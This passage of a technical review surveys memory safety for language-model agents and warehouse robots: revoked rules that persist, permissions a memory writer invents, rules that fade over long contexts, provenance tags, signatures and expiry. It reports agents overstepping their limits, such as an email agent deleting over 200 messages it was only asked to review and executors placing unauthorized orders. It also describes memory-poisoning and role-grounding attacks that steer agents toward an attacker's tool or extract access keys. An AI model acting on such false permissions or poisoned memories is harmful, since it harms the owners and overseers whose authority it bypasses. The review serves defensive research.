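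The agent's own log can also preserve a revoked rule. Shen and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had acted on the old rule and stored its decision as a new record, which the filter had no basis for removing. Despite the filter, a new agent on a related task acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs when the decision was saved directly, as an application might do. The rate was 7.5% when the decision went through Graphiti's ordinary intake, which discarded most of them. A robot that logs "entered aisle 4 alone, job completed" could preserve the old permission in the same way, especially if it saves lessons after each task as Thea does.

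### A guard that checks rules at the moment of reading

For memory systems that lack a usable filter, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the store and withholds records without deleting them. It first withholds any record with a visible revocation mark, then compares the remaining records in pairs. If two conflict and their timestamps show which is older, it withholds the older one and reports the reason to the application.

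Two records conflict if they are about the same subject and appear to contradict each other. The guard tests for a shared subject by comparing their main words:

overlap = number of shared words ÷ number of words in the shorter record

The guard detects a conflict between two records only if their main words overlap by at least 0.45 and the records also contain a pair of opposite words, quantities that don't match, or different numbers of negations. "Escort needed in aisle 4" and "no escort needed in aisle 4" would meet both conditions. "The robot may enter aisle 4 alone" and "a colleague must accompany the robot in aisle 4" share about three of five main words, an overlap of 0.6, but they mention the same number and neither contains a negation. Unless "alone" and "accompany" are on the guard's list of opposites, the guard would send both rules to the planner.

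When the timestamps are missing, the guard keeps both records and reports the conflict. An early version instead treated the order of the search results as the order in which people wrote the rules. But the search orders results by relevance, and the revoked rule often comes first. On a store with no dates or marks, this version kept the revoked rule, withheld the current one, and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

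The finished guard matched the filter's 0% wherever a mark was visible, which is unsurprising because it reads the same mark. Its other step had mixed results when the software received the rule change as ordinary text:

- On Mem0, it reduced unsafe actions to 0 of 810. The filter alone had left 5 with Mem0's default settings and 24 with the altered ones.
- On Zep, it reduced them only from 364 to 315 of 810. Zep splits one policy across several links and revokes only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked records.
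- On Graphiti and Cognee, it made matters slightly worse, with 83 unsafe actions instead of 81 and 53 instead of 44. It had matched conflicting pairs that were not an old rule and its replacement.

Wrong matches can be dangerous because the guard may withhold a valid prohibition. On the altered Mem0, it withheld 6 of 24 current facts.

The guard also treats the newer of two conflicting rules as the valid one, which works for honest updates but not for poisoning. If an attacker enters "no escort needed in aisle 4" again today, the guard would withhold the site manager's withdrawal of that rule because the withdrawal is older. An origin check could catch the attacker's entry, but it would accept the manager's own outdated rule because the manager wrote it.

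### Permissions that nobody gave

The old aisle 4 rule was valid once, but memory software can also record a permission that nobody gave, or keep one because an update failed. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) introduces EAL-Bench, a benchmark that measures these failures when no attacker is involved.

In EAL-Bench, one language model (the writer) turns a long series of workplace messages into a memory. In those messages, people grant, narrow and withdraw permissions for purchases, security changes and financial trades. Another model (the executor) later receives a request and sees the memory but not the messages. Ordinary code with access to the true permissions decides whether the request was authorized. Each authorized request is paired with an unauthorized one that differs in a single detail.

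In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". Although this record doesn't authorize any purchases, the writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for them.

The result depended mostly on how the writer updated the memory. The table gives averages over the three kinds of work, seven writers and two executors.

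| How the writer built the memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated after each batch of messages | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Free text, updated after each batch | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three batches | 4.3% | 96.0% |

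When structured records were updated batch by batch, the memory falsely showed up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests as permitted. The executors carried out these requests in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memories with correct ones, the executors carried out unauthorized requests in 1 of 390 trials. The executors were therefore following their memory correctly, and more careful ones would have found nothing in the faulty memory to show that the requests were unauthorized.

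The false permissions had two main causes. In purchasing and finance, writers mostly treated a passing mention of an old permission as a new grant. When Cerruti and colleagues varied only the number of such mentions, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorized requests with no mentions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. A shift note reading "as before, the robot can do aisle 4 on its own" might have this effect in the warehouse. In cybersecurity, the usual cause was a failed update. The writer produced a change in an invalid format, the software rejected it after one retry, and the old permission stayed in place.

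A fix for one cause can worsen the other. Telling the writer to record only permissions from an authorized approver reduced the rate of unauthorized actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance, but raised it from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where the instruction led to more rejected updates. Rebuilding the memory from the full history helped in all three kinds of work, but required up to three times the writer's usual input. The benefit could be brief. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

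EAL-Bench also gives a little evidence on the opposite error, in which an agent refuses to do something it is allowed to do. Shen and colleagues' scenarios can't show this error because they all pair an old permission with a new prohibition. When the memory was free text updated in batches, executors failed to carry out 9.8% of authorized requests, compared with 2.6% when the writer had seen the full history at once. Some of the difference probably comes from permissions that the memory had missed or lost. The benchmark does not report lifted prohibitions separately, so how often agents keep obeying them is unclear.

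### Valid prohibitions that fade

Cerruti and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent stopped following a rule that was still valid. In February 2026, an email agent's software condensed its history and lost the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that it had only been asked to review.

A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models in a scripted software-debugging conversation. Early on, the model read a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long report that tested all eight rules. Some trials also included descriptions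 of 20 extra tools to lengthen the context.

In the trials without extra tools, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so an operator who checked only for that would have seen no problem. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same ban fell from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 31B never broke a rule in these trials.

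The evidence that prohibitions in general fade is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Gamage has rule-by-rule data for only four models, and most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral Large 3 also got worse at avoiding code blocks, but compliance with the other prohibitions mostly stayed above 85% in all four models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with one of the requirements, a closing tag, was only 23% to 47%. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether rules with real consequences fade at the same rate. A required phrase may also last longer simply because it appears in the model's earlier answers, whereas a missing bullet point leaves no reminder.

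Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents still followed consequential rules, such as asking for approval before deleting email, after a long digression. The user stated the rule, talked about other things for 56 to 160 turns, and then resumed the task. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent completed the task unsafely in this condition but safely when the user repeated the rule. GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5% of cases, and failure rates across the seven models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

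Their remedy keeps safety rules in a separate library, along with the situations where each one applies. When a task resumes, the software adds the matching rules to the model's current input and checks each proposed action against them. With both steps, GPT-5.5 had no failures and the other models had failure rates between 0% and 3.3%. Most of the gain comes from restoring the rules, which on its own reduced failures from 27.8% to 3.7% for Qwen3.5-4B, the model that failed most often. Gamage also recommends repeating prohibitions at intervals, though none of the three experimental conditions in that study included this.

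Restoring old rules could make the aisle 4 problem worse if the library still holds the revoked one, so a system that repeats its rules also has to check that they are still in force. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) separately scores how well models drop revoked memories and how well they keep lasting constraints. The five small language models tested passed 62% to 88% of the revocation tests and 88% to 100% of the constraint tests. The smallest model obeyed all 24 constraints but passed only 15 of the 24 revocation tests. Each model took too few tests for a reliable ranking, but the results show that a model can remember rules well without being equally good at dropping them.

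### What carries over to robots

The studies above used text agents in office work, so their percentages should not be applied to robots. The agents often chose between two listed actions, while a robot has to plan and carry out a whole job, and it may fail or a person may stop it before it finishes.

The problem carries over to any robot whose planner is a language model that reads stored rules as text. If the store returns two contradictory rules without showing which is still in force, the planner faces the same conflict as the office agents. A robot that loads its whole memory for every task, as CarryOn and MessyMem do, loads the old rule without having to search for it. Deleting withdrawn rules avoids the conflict only if the software recognises the withdrawal, which Mem0, LangMem and Cognee failed to do with ordinary text. Rules should be less likely to fade for a robot that rereads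 them before each task than for one that relies on a single long conversation.

No published experiment appears to have explicitly revoked a robot's rule and then measured whether the robot kept following it. The available tests on physical robots concern remembered facts. *GLOVE* (2026) describes a small robot in a cardboard maze that returned to where it remembered a blue block and found a green one. It recovered by checking its memory against the camera. *REMM* (2026) reports 51 physical trials, including some in which a robot had to discard a remembered result that new evidence contradicted.

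The closest robot test of a changed rule is a simulation in *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot pushed objects at a site with an unstated rule about which choices were acceptable. The robot learned the rule from yes-or-no feedback, and in three of the six job sequences the rule changed without notice. *CRAFT* compares its method, which combines remembered cases with inferred rules, with a language-model agent that kept examples and editable notes. In 30 jobs after the change, the *CRAFT* method completed 21 acceptably and started a wrong action in 9. The language-model agent completed 23 acceptably and started a wrong action in 4.

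These samples are small, and sometimes the old and new rules allowed the same action, so a success doesn't prove that the robot had learned the new rule. In a larger test of decisions alone, the method relied on memories from before the change when a situation recurred. Zhang and colleagues tried removing an old approval whenever a person rejected the same action in the same situation, but this closed only about 5% of the gap to a system that knew the rule. This kind of learning also starts only after a mistake, so in aisle 4 the first correction would come after the robot had gone in alone.

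## What can a record of each entry's origin prevent?

A record of origin can stop a weak claim from gaining authority as the robot's software copies, summarises and reuses it. It can also expose an entry that someone wrote into the store outside the normal route. But it can't show whether a claim is true, so it does little against a false sticker or an outdated rule that came from the right person.

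### What a provenance tag must hold

A *provenance tag* is attached to an entry and records who or what produced the entry, when, and from which earlier entries. Most of the robot memories described so far keep only part of this information. MessyMem, for example, records whether a property came from perception or interaction.

*BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot memory with a much fuller tag. Each record holds an object, a property and its value, the place, and the map version. It separately lists when a sensor captured the evidence, when the software stored it, and what period the claim covers. It also has a confidence score, a revision number, links to the original observations, and a status (observed, inferred, conflicting, stale or unknown). Speech transcripts keep the speaker's identity and a link to the audio. The record has no field for who may change or revoke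 it, although the software checks permissions separately.

Suppose a visitor tells the warehouse robot that the loading bay is clear. A full tag for that claim might contain the following:

| Field | Content for the visitor's claim |
|---|---|
| Source | Speech, through the robot's microphone |
| Speaker or sensor | A visitor with no authority over zones |
| Time | Heard on Tuesday at 10:42, about the bay at that moment |
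| Pose (the robot's position and heading) | Aisle 2, facing away from the bay |
| Supporting evidence | An audio clip, and no image of the bay |
| Parent entries | None |
| Who may change or revoke it | The site manager or the shift supervisor |

The pose is useful here because it shows that the robot couldn't see the bay when it stored the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how software agents record their evidence, also wants links in the other direction, from an entry to the claims and actions it later influenced. (A later section covers how such links help to undo damage.)

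Software can use the tag at several points. Before storing an entry, it can check the evidence, as BetaMem does by comparing each proposed update with the original observation. When the planner reads the memory, the software can withhold entries the planner isn't allowed to use and rank the rest by trust. It can check again after the planner chooses an action, because evidence good enough to answer a question may be too weak to justify driving into the bay.

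These checks depend on the model filling in the tags correctly. In BetaMem, training raised the share of the model's memory updates that followed the system's writing rules from 50.9% to 86.2%, so 13.8% still failed. Liu and colleagues tested how well the memory supports answering questions and carrying out tasks, but not how well it resists an attacker.

### What the robot saw and what people told it

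*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsMem, a memory for household robots that stores observations and reports separately. An event enters the memory only if the robot was in a position to observe it. When a person speaks, ObsMem records that the robot heard the statement and stores the claim itself in a separate "reported" record. For example, ObsMem stores a laptop's location as an observed fact if the robot sees itself put the laptop on the sofa, but only as a reported claim if Bob says the laptop is there.

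ObsMem also gives each fact a status, using fixed rules:

- **Fresh:** the robot observed the fact directly, and nothing has happened since that could have changed it.
- **Stale:** the robot knows the fact only from a report, or a later event could have changed it.
- **Uncertain:** several later events could have changed it, or a smaller number involving several people.
- **Contradicted:** the robot has evidence against it.

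A "stale" fact here is only unconfirmed and may well be true. Under these rules, the visitor's claim about the bay could not become fresh until the robot had seen the bay for itself. The planner would still receive the claim, because ObsMem reports the status but does not forbid any action.

Zhang and colleagues tested ObsMem on simulated households where people and a robot move objects and change device settings over several days. On 310 questions about these histories, ObsMem scored 0.713 out of 1, and the best of four other memory systems scored 0.575. On 21 planning tasks, the scores were 0.684 and 0.542.

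They then removed parts of ObsMem and repeated the test on 62 questions. Without access to the statuses, the score fell from 0.699 to 0.651, the smallest drop among the four parts they removed. The judge gave each answer 0 to 3 points, so ObsMem lost about 9 points out of 186. Five of those points came from six questions about changes that stayed hidden until the robot observed them, where ObsMem's score fell from 5 of 18 possible points to 0. This fits the idea that the statuses help most when the robot has missed something, but six questions are far too few to establish it.

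The experiment also left the "observed" and "reported" labels in place, so nobody has measured the effect of losing them. The simulator gave ObsMem each object's correct identity and specified who could see each event, and no one in the households tried to deceive the robot. A real robot would have to work out from its sensors who was speaking and what it had seen.

### How a visitor's remark becomes a map entry

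The robot may later record the visitor's remark as fact. That evening, it summarises its day and includes "loading bay clear". The mapping software reads the summary and creates a zone entry that marks the bay as clear. If the software bases an entry's trust on its last writer, the zone gets the mapping software's high trust, and the visitor has in effect edited the map.

Cerruti and colleagues measured a similar step in text agents by feeding an agent's own action log back into its history. The model that maintained the memory created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines were neutral. The false permissions raised unauthorized actions by less than three percentage points, while the rate at which agents carried out legitimate requests fell by 14.3 points.

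*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the loss of a source's identity *provenance laundering* and proposes a simple rule against it. A memory may preserve information from a source, but it must not raise that source's authority. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, apply much the same idea to software agents that share a memory, and calculate the trust in an entry from its whole ancestry:

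trust = S × I × F × P × V × A, with a maximum of 1

- **S** is the lowest trust score among the original sources, or 0.80 if the software has no record of a source.
- **I** starts at 1. The software multiplies it by 0.25 if the ancestry includes an untrusted or poisoned source, by 0.45 for a private one and by 0.15 for a revoked one.
- **F** starts at 1 and falls with rewriting, by 0.10 for a summary and a further 0.03 for each derived entry.
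- **P** is 1 if the agent has permission to read the entry and 0 if it doesn't.
- **V** adds a bonus of 5% for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 20%.
- **A** is the reliability of the last writer, normally 0.95.

To apply this to the bay, assume that the visitor has a trust score of 0.30 and counts as an untrusted source. The zone entry comes from a summary and is two steps from the original remark, so F is 1 − 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.84. The trust in the zone entry is

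0.30 × 0.25 × 0.84 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.06

The table compares this with three other histories, in which the site manager has a trust score of 1 and counts as one highly trusted ancestor.

| How the zone entry arose | Trust from the last writer | Trust from the ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor, then summary, then zone | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| The same, but the summary has lost its link to the visitor | 0.95 | 0.66 |
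| Site manager, then summary, then zone | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Site manager, then zone | 0.95 | 0.97 |

MAP-Graph requires a trust score of 0.30 to answer a question, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action, and 0.85 for a high-risk action. If driving into the bay is high-risk, a robot that scores trust by the last writer could do it in all four cases. A robot that scores trust by the entry's ancestry could do it only when the zone comes directly from the manager. When the manager's statement has been summarised, the score falls just below 0.85, and the robot would have to ask someone. A robot that summarises heavily would therefore ask more often, even about true entries.

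The second row is worrying because losing the link to the visitor raises the trust from 0.06 to 0.66, which is enough for a medium-risk action. This happens because an entry with no recorded source gets a score of 0.80 for S. An attacker benefits whenever the software loses track of a source, so a missing record should lower trust. However, a strict default would also make the robot distrust everything it stored before it had tags.

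The thresholds have another weakness, because the final check compares them with only the highest trust score among the entries that support an action. If the visitor's remark were not marked "untrusted", a well-supported entry about the drum's position could be enough for the whole trip to pass the check, even though that entry provides no evidence about the floor.

MAP-Graph separates permission, which determines who may use an entry, from trust, which measures how good the entry is as evidence. A contractor's cleaning robot may be barred from reading a customer's stock list even if the list is accurate, while every robot may read the visitor's remark even if it is weak evidence. MAP-Graph removes forbidden entries before it ranks the rest, so a forbidden entry can't be retrieved just because it closely matches the query.

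### Tests with and without ancestry

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research. In each task, a small language model played four roles in turn and ended by proposing an action, which the software simulated. In 450 of the tasks, the memory contained information from a poisoned source.

| Version | Unsafe actions, all tasks | Successful attacks, poisoned tasks | Forbidden reads that succeeded |
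|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 1.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Tags on each entry, but no ancestry | 20.81% | 36.44% | 43.08% |
| No trust scores | 8.56% | 0% | 0% |
| No permission filter | 0.04% | 0.22% | 100% |
| No check before the action | 27.00% | 34.89% | 0% |
| All provenance components removed | 27.89% | 29.33% | 100% |
| No memory at all | 28.81% | 33.56% | None attempted |

The version with tags but no ancestry had the same kinds of information about each entry as the full system, but it checked only the current entry, not the earlier sources behind it. The attack succeeded in more than a third of the poisoned tasks. This is the closest test of the difference between the two trust columns for the loading bay.

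The attack rate was about as high with no memory at all, so the model would have approved many of these actions anyway. MAP-Graph helped mostly because its check before each action blocked them. The attack rate stayed at 0% even without the trust scores, because a plain rule that blocks any high-risk action with a marked source in its ancestry was enough. In other tasks, removing the scores raised the rate of unsafe actions from 1.52% to 8.56%.

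Removing the permission filter raised overall task success from 94.96% to 96.00%, because the agents could use restricted information. It also let every forbidden read succeed. A team that measured only task success would have concluded that the filter hurt performance.

The system correctly allowed the action in 90.22% of harmless tasks, compared with 89.00% with all the provenance components removed. But it chose exactly the right response in only 72.70% of all tasks, mostly because it picked a different safe response, such as withholding information when it should have blocked the action.

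The benchmark marked sources as untrusted, private or revoked in advance. The tests therefore show that MAP-Graph can carry a warning through a chain of entries. They don't show that it can identify a source that needs a warning when nobody has marked it, such as the poisoned sticker on the drum. The software also cleared the memory after every task, so the results don't cover errors that build up over months.

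### Signed entries

A tag is of little use if an attacker can forge it. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, has a trusted server sign each entry as the software writes it. The server computes the signature from the entry's text, the session and the time, using a secret key:

signature = HMAC(key, text + session + time)

HMAC is a standard method for signing entries, and the chance of producing a valid signature without the key is negligible. When the agent searches its memory, the software ignores every entry that lacks a valid signature.

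Sharma tested this on an agent that answers questions about company policy, using 15 false policies that an attacker wanted it to repeat. Without a defence, the agent repeated a false policy in 93–100% of cases when the attacker wrote it straight into the database. Filters that looked for suspicious text barely changed this rate, while signatures reduced it to 0%.

In a warehouse, signatures would stop an intruder who can access the map database but not the signing key. An intruder with an administrator's login could still add a false zone, because the server would sign it. In Sharma's tests, when signatures were the only defence, attackers who wrote through an ordinary account succeeded in 93–100% of cases.

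The agent can sign a false entry itself. In another test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote the false claim into its own memory. Without a defence, the agent later repeated the claim in 65.3% of trials. The signatures on these entries were valid, so Sharma relied on a second defence, in which the agent answers each question five times and gives the majority answer. Each time, it sees five entries drawn at random from the 20 most relevant. A single poisoned entry has a 25% chance of appearing in any one draw, and a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five. With this defence, the agent repeated the claim in 5.3% of trials.

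The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. The 10.4% limit rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries and 68.4% with three. By the same arithmetic, a true entry that nothing else supports would usually be outvoted too, so a robot could ignore its only record of a spill. The method also needs ten model calls per question, and it lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 90% to 85%.

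Signatures on individual entries have two further problems for robots. If someone deletes the zone around a spill, all the remaining entries still have valid signatures. Sharma assumes that the attacker can only add entries. Changing the key, which Sharma recommends every 30 to 90 days, also invalidates every earlier memory. A robot that has worked in one building for months would lose its map at each change unless the server re-signed the old entries, including any poisoned ones.

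### Authority that a summary cannot raise

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) sets what each entry may be used for when it is written. The software assigns the entry an origin based on the channel it came through, never on its text. Entries from users and trusted tools can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform one, and text from outside can't justify anything. An entry that draws on several sources gets the least trusted origin among them. The visitor's remark, the summary and the zone entry therefore couldn't justify sending the robot into the bay, even though the mapping software wrote the zone entry.

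This would make outside information useless without some way to confirm it, so Louck provides two methods. Either two independent trusted sources confirm the specific fact the action depends on, or a user approves that one action. For the bay, the sources might be a leak detector in the floor and the cleaning team's records. Ten visitors who all say the bay is clear would not count, and neither would two systems that take their data from the same place.

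Louck tested the design on eight language models in tasks such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. In the table, a "laundered" attack is one that reached the agent through its own summary, through a trusted tool that repeated the attacker's text, or through several planted entries that agreed with one another.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
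| Trust score based on the text | 0% | 68% |
| Links to earlier entries, trusted if a link is missing | 0% | 47% |
| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% |

Louck's method approved the same legitimate actions as the undefended agent. When he removed the option of confirming outside information, the attack success rate stayed at 0%, but task success fell from 96% to 77%. He also ran the method on Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. The undefended agent followed the false memory in 50.0% of 96 episodes, and the protected one never did. The rewriting did not affect the labels because a separate monitor stored them.

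The third row has the same weakness as the lost link in the loading bay example. Louck tried the opposite default, which blocks an action when the links are inconclusive. This stopped attacks through summaries, but attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time. This default also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

Louck gives a proof that no outside text can cause a consequential action unless someone has confirmed it in one of the two ways. A computer checked this in every reachable state of a small model with three memory entries and up to two sessions, and a partly manual argument extends it to larger models. The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent tells people, so the robot could still assure a colleague that the bay is clear. It also assumes the software labels each channel correctly. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted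 sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

Labels are harder to get right on a robot than on an office agent. Anyone nearby can speak into the microphone, and software that labels all speech as coming from a user would give the visitor the same authority as the site manager. The camera is a bigger problem. Louck would treat everything from vision as untrusted until something else confirms it, and for most robots that covers nearly the whole scene graph. A second look through the same camera would not be independent confirmation. The owner would have to either approve many actions by hand or trust the camera, which would let the sticker through. Neither Sharma nor Louck tested a robot.

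### When the origin is genuine and the entry is still wrong

The false "water" entry would have an accurate and detailed tag, because it came from the robot's own camera with the correct time and pose and a sharp photograph of the label. ObsMem would treat it as a direct observation, and the server would sign it. The sticker study from an earlier section worked this way. A tag could still help a little by recording that the robot identified the contents from printed text, so that it looks for other evidence before it pours the liquid or stacks the drum beside a heater.

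A revoked rule, such as the site manager's old permission for aisle 4, also has a genuine origin, so the software has to check on every read whether the rule is still in force, as the revocation study found. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a related gap. A check that looks only at origin accepts genuine messages from the user even if someone has repeated, reordered or omitted some of them. An attacker could hide the manager's withdrawal and leave the original permission, and every message the robot received would be authentic. The paper's own check requires the complete sequence of the user's messages in the right order, but it works only within one session, and the manager's rule has to last for months.

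In the *role-grounding attack*, the statement is true and its source has the correct label, but the memory assigns it to the wrong person. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, tested it on text agents that read one another's posts on a simulated social platform. The attacker's agent publishes a conversation in which its own user says they prefer a certain weather tool. The post states who published it and whose conversation it is, but the victim's agent stores "the user prefers this tool" as a fact about its own user.

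Across five memory systems and six language models, the victim's agent then chose the attacker's tool for 92.37% of requests on average. Without manipulation, an agent choosing among ten similar tools would pick each about 10% of the time. A version of the attack that also tried to extract private information, such as an access key, succeeded in 69.57% of cases. A language model that reviewed the posts for malicious content classified all of them as harmless.

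The agent made the error when it wrote the memory. In the three systems that Bu and colleagues examined closely, 76–99% of the stored entries attributed the preference to the victim's own user and left out the attacker. Those entries led the agent to the attacker's tool in 93–96% of cases. In the two systems where the agent also retrieved entries with the correct owner, those entries led it to the attacker's tool in only 8–9% of cases, so the attack depends mostly on wrong attribution.

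A warehouse robot could make the same mistake with a log from another site. The log might accurately quote that site's manager as saying, "The robot may enter aisle 4 without an escort." If the robot stores this as "the manager allows entry to aisle 4 without an escort", it has a permission that its own manager never gave. The tag would correctly name the other site's log as the source, so it also needs a field that records whose rule this is and where it applies.

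Bu and colleagues tried placing a reminder before each memory update, with the publisher's name and a warning that "user" in a quotation meant someone else. With one language model, the reminder reduced the average success rate from 94.32% to 32.36%. The result depended heavily on the memory system, with rates of 6.36% for A-MEM and 57.27% for MemOS.

They conclude that existing defences based on provenance do not cover this attack, but their experiments don't fully support that. The publisher's name stayed attached to every post, but the agents received it only as information, and no check in the described set-up used it to block an action. Louck's method would label the post as outside text whoever the preference belonged to, and would probably refuse any risky action that depended on it. It would also refuse what the robot had correctly learned from the other site until someone confirmed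 it.

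## When should a stored label, rule or zone expire?

A permission such as "loading bay clear" should expire quickly, while a warning such as "solvent here" should stay until there is good evidence that the danger has gone. Most published designs treat the two alike and set lifetimes by how often things move, regardless of what the robot might do once an entry expires.

Expiry is useful against poisoning because nobody has to notice the attack. A false "clear" with a genuine origin passes every check on its source, but a one-day lifetime still ends it after a day. There are four basic designs:

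| Design | When "loading bay clear" ends | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 24 hours after the robot stored it | A clock |
| Gradual loss of confidence | When the estimated chance that it is still true falls below a threshold | A good estimate of how long such entries stay true |
| Expiry triggered by an event | At a shift change, a delivery or a new rule | A signal that the event happened, and a link from the event to the entry |
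| Removal on contrary evidence | When the robot sees goods in the bay | A view of the bay, and sensors that can detect the change |

### How long a true entry stays true

The usual basis for gradual loss of confidence is the *persistence filter*, which Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016) introduced in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*. It borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Here the event is that an object leaves the place where the robot saw it. If objects leave at a constant rate λ, the chance that one is still there after time t is

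S(t) = e^(−λt)

The average stay is 1/λ, and the chance falls to one half after ln(2)/λ. If the average stay is 30 days, the chance is 79% after 7 days and 50% after about 21.

That is the estimate if the robot never looks again. When it does look, the filter also accounts for the detector's error rates. Suppose the detector misses 10% of objects that are present and reports 10% of those that are absent. After 7 days, one sighting raises the chance from 79% to 97%, and one failed look lowers it to 30%. A second failed look immediately afterwards lowers it to 4%, if the detector's errors on the two looks are independent. The software removes the object from the map when the chance falls below a chosen threshold.

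Rosen and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, on one object at a time. The filter made better removal decisions than a rule that always accepts the latest reading. But that rule had a lower average error when the detector was accurate and visits were rare, because the filter's confidence kept falling for objects that were still there.

Confidence in a stored label doesn't have to fall at a constant rate. Rosen and colleagues give the example of an office where objects move only during working hours. In the warehouse, confidence in "loading bay clear" could fall quickly while lorries are arriving and hardly at all overnight.

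*Perpetua* (2025) lists three weaknesses of the original filter. It allows for only one pattern of change, it requires the rate to be known in advance, and it treats a vanished object as gone for good. The last assumption is a poor fit for a spill that recurs under a leaking valve. *Perpetua* adds a second kind of filter for objects that reappear, and *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) extends this approach to scene graphs.

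The 79% is the chance that an entry is still true a week later, assuming the object was there at the start. That assumption is the most important one for poisoning. A poisoned entry was false from the first day, so the robot can't use its age to judge whether it is poisoned. Expiry can still limit how long the entry does harm.

### Choosing the lifetime

Lifetimes can be set by object type. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) includes a hand-written table of this kind as a baseline, with lifetimes of one day for bread, one to three days for mugs, 5 to 14 days for chairs, and ten years for sinks. But labels are an unreliable guide, since a standard vision model correctly named the exact type of only about a third of the objects in the paper's data.

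Their own method, HiPer, looks up objects of similar appearance and size and uses how long they stayed in place to estimate how long a new object will stay. It then adjusts the estimate as the robot sees the object stay or move. In 116 of 120 simulated test sequences, HiPer was better than a standard persistence filter at predicting which objects would stay. Its starting estimates also beat the alternatives on scans of 47 real indoor environments.

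How long an object stays in place can depend more on its context than its type. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026) point out in *PreSIST* that a car at a traffic light will probably leave within seconds, while a parked one may stay for hours. Their system uses a vision-language model to describe the scene and the object, then estimates the times by which 25% and 75% of comparable objects would have moved. It would presumably give a drum on a trolley a shorter lifetime than one on a rack. An attacker might be able to lengthen the estimate with a printed sign that reads "permanent storage", though nobody has tested this.

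### VLM-DEWM counts failed looks

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-DEWM*, describe a memory for factory robots in which confidence falls only when the robot scans a zone and doesn't find an object it expected there. Each miss multiplies the object's confidence score by 0.95. The score determines which of three states the entry is in:

| State | Score | Consecutive misses needed | Effect |
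|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.6 to 1 | None | The planner uses the entry normally |
| Uncertain | 0.1 to 0.6 | 10 | The planner adds a check before the robot handles the object |
| Archived | Below 0.1 | 45 | The software moves the entry to disk, out of normal searches |

At two scans a day, a missing drum's entry would become uncertain after five days and be archived after about 23. One new sighting returns the score to 1, even for an archived entry.

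The score changes only when the robot looks, so if the robot doesn't visit the loading bay for a month, an object recorded there keeps the same score, although the software does widen its estimate of where the object might be. The rule also counts an object as missed if it was in the zone but hidden behind a pallet. HiPer avoids this by checking whether the object's position was in view, and changes nothing if it wasn't.

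VLM-DEWM's reported completion rate was 94% in 50 simulated assembly trials, compared with 72% for the best competing system. In a simulated town, it correctly tracked 93% of out-of-view objects, compared with 56% for that competitor. On a real robot arm, it completed 95% of assembly trials, some of which included deliberate disturbances such as a dropped part.

These figures are weak evidence on whether 0.95 is a good decay rate, because Tang and colleagues never ran the system without the decay rule and the simulations supplied perfect object outlines and positions. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the system stores perception errors in the same way as correct observations. The entry for the drum with the false "water" sticker would stay active indefinitely, because the robot finds a drum there every time it looks.

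### DynaMem deletes what the camera sees through

*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a voxel map that removes entries only when new evidence contradicts them, not after a set time. If the camera sees a wall 1.8 m away, any stored voxel between the camera and the wall must be empty, so the software deletes it. The software ignores depth readings beyond 2 m because they are too noisy.

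Liu and colleagues tested DynaMem on a real mobile robot in three rooms and kept moving the objects. The robot completed 70% of 30 pick-and-drop requests, compared with 30% for a system with a static map. The static system failed in 53.3% of trials because it couldn't find an object that had moved, while DynaMem failed for that reason in 6.7%. In two New York apartments, DynaMem succeeded in 9 of 17 trials.

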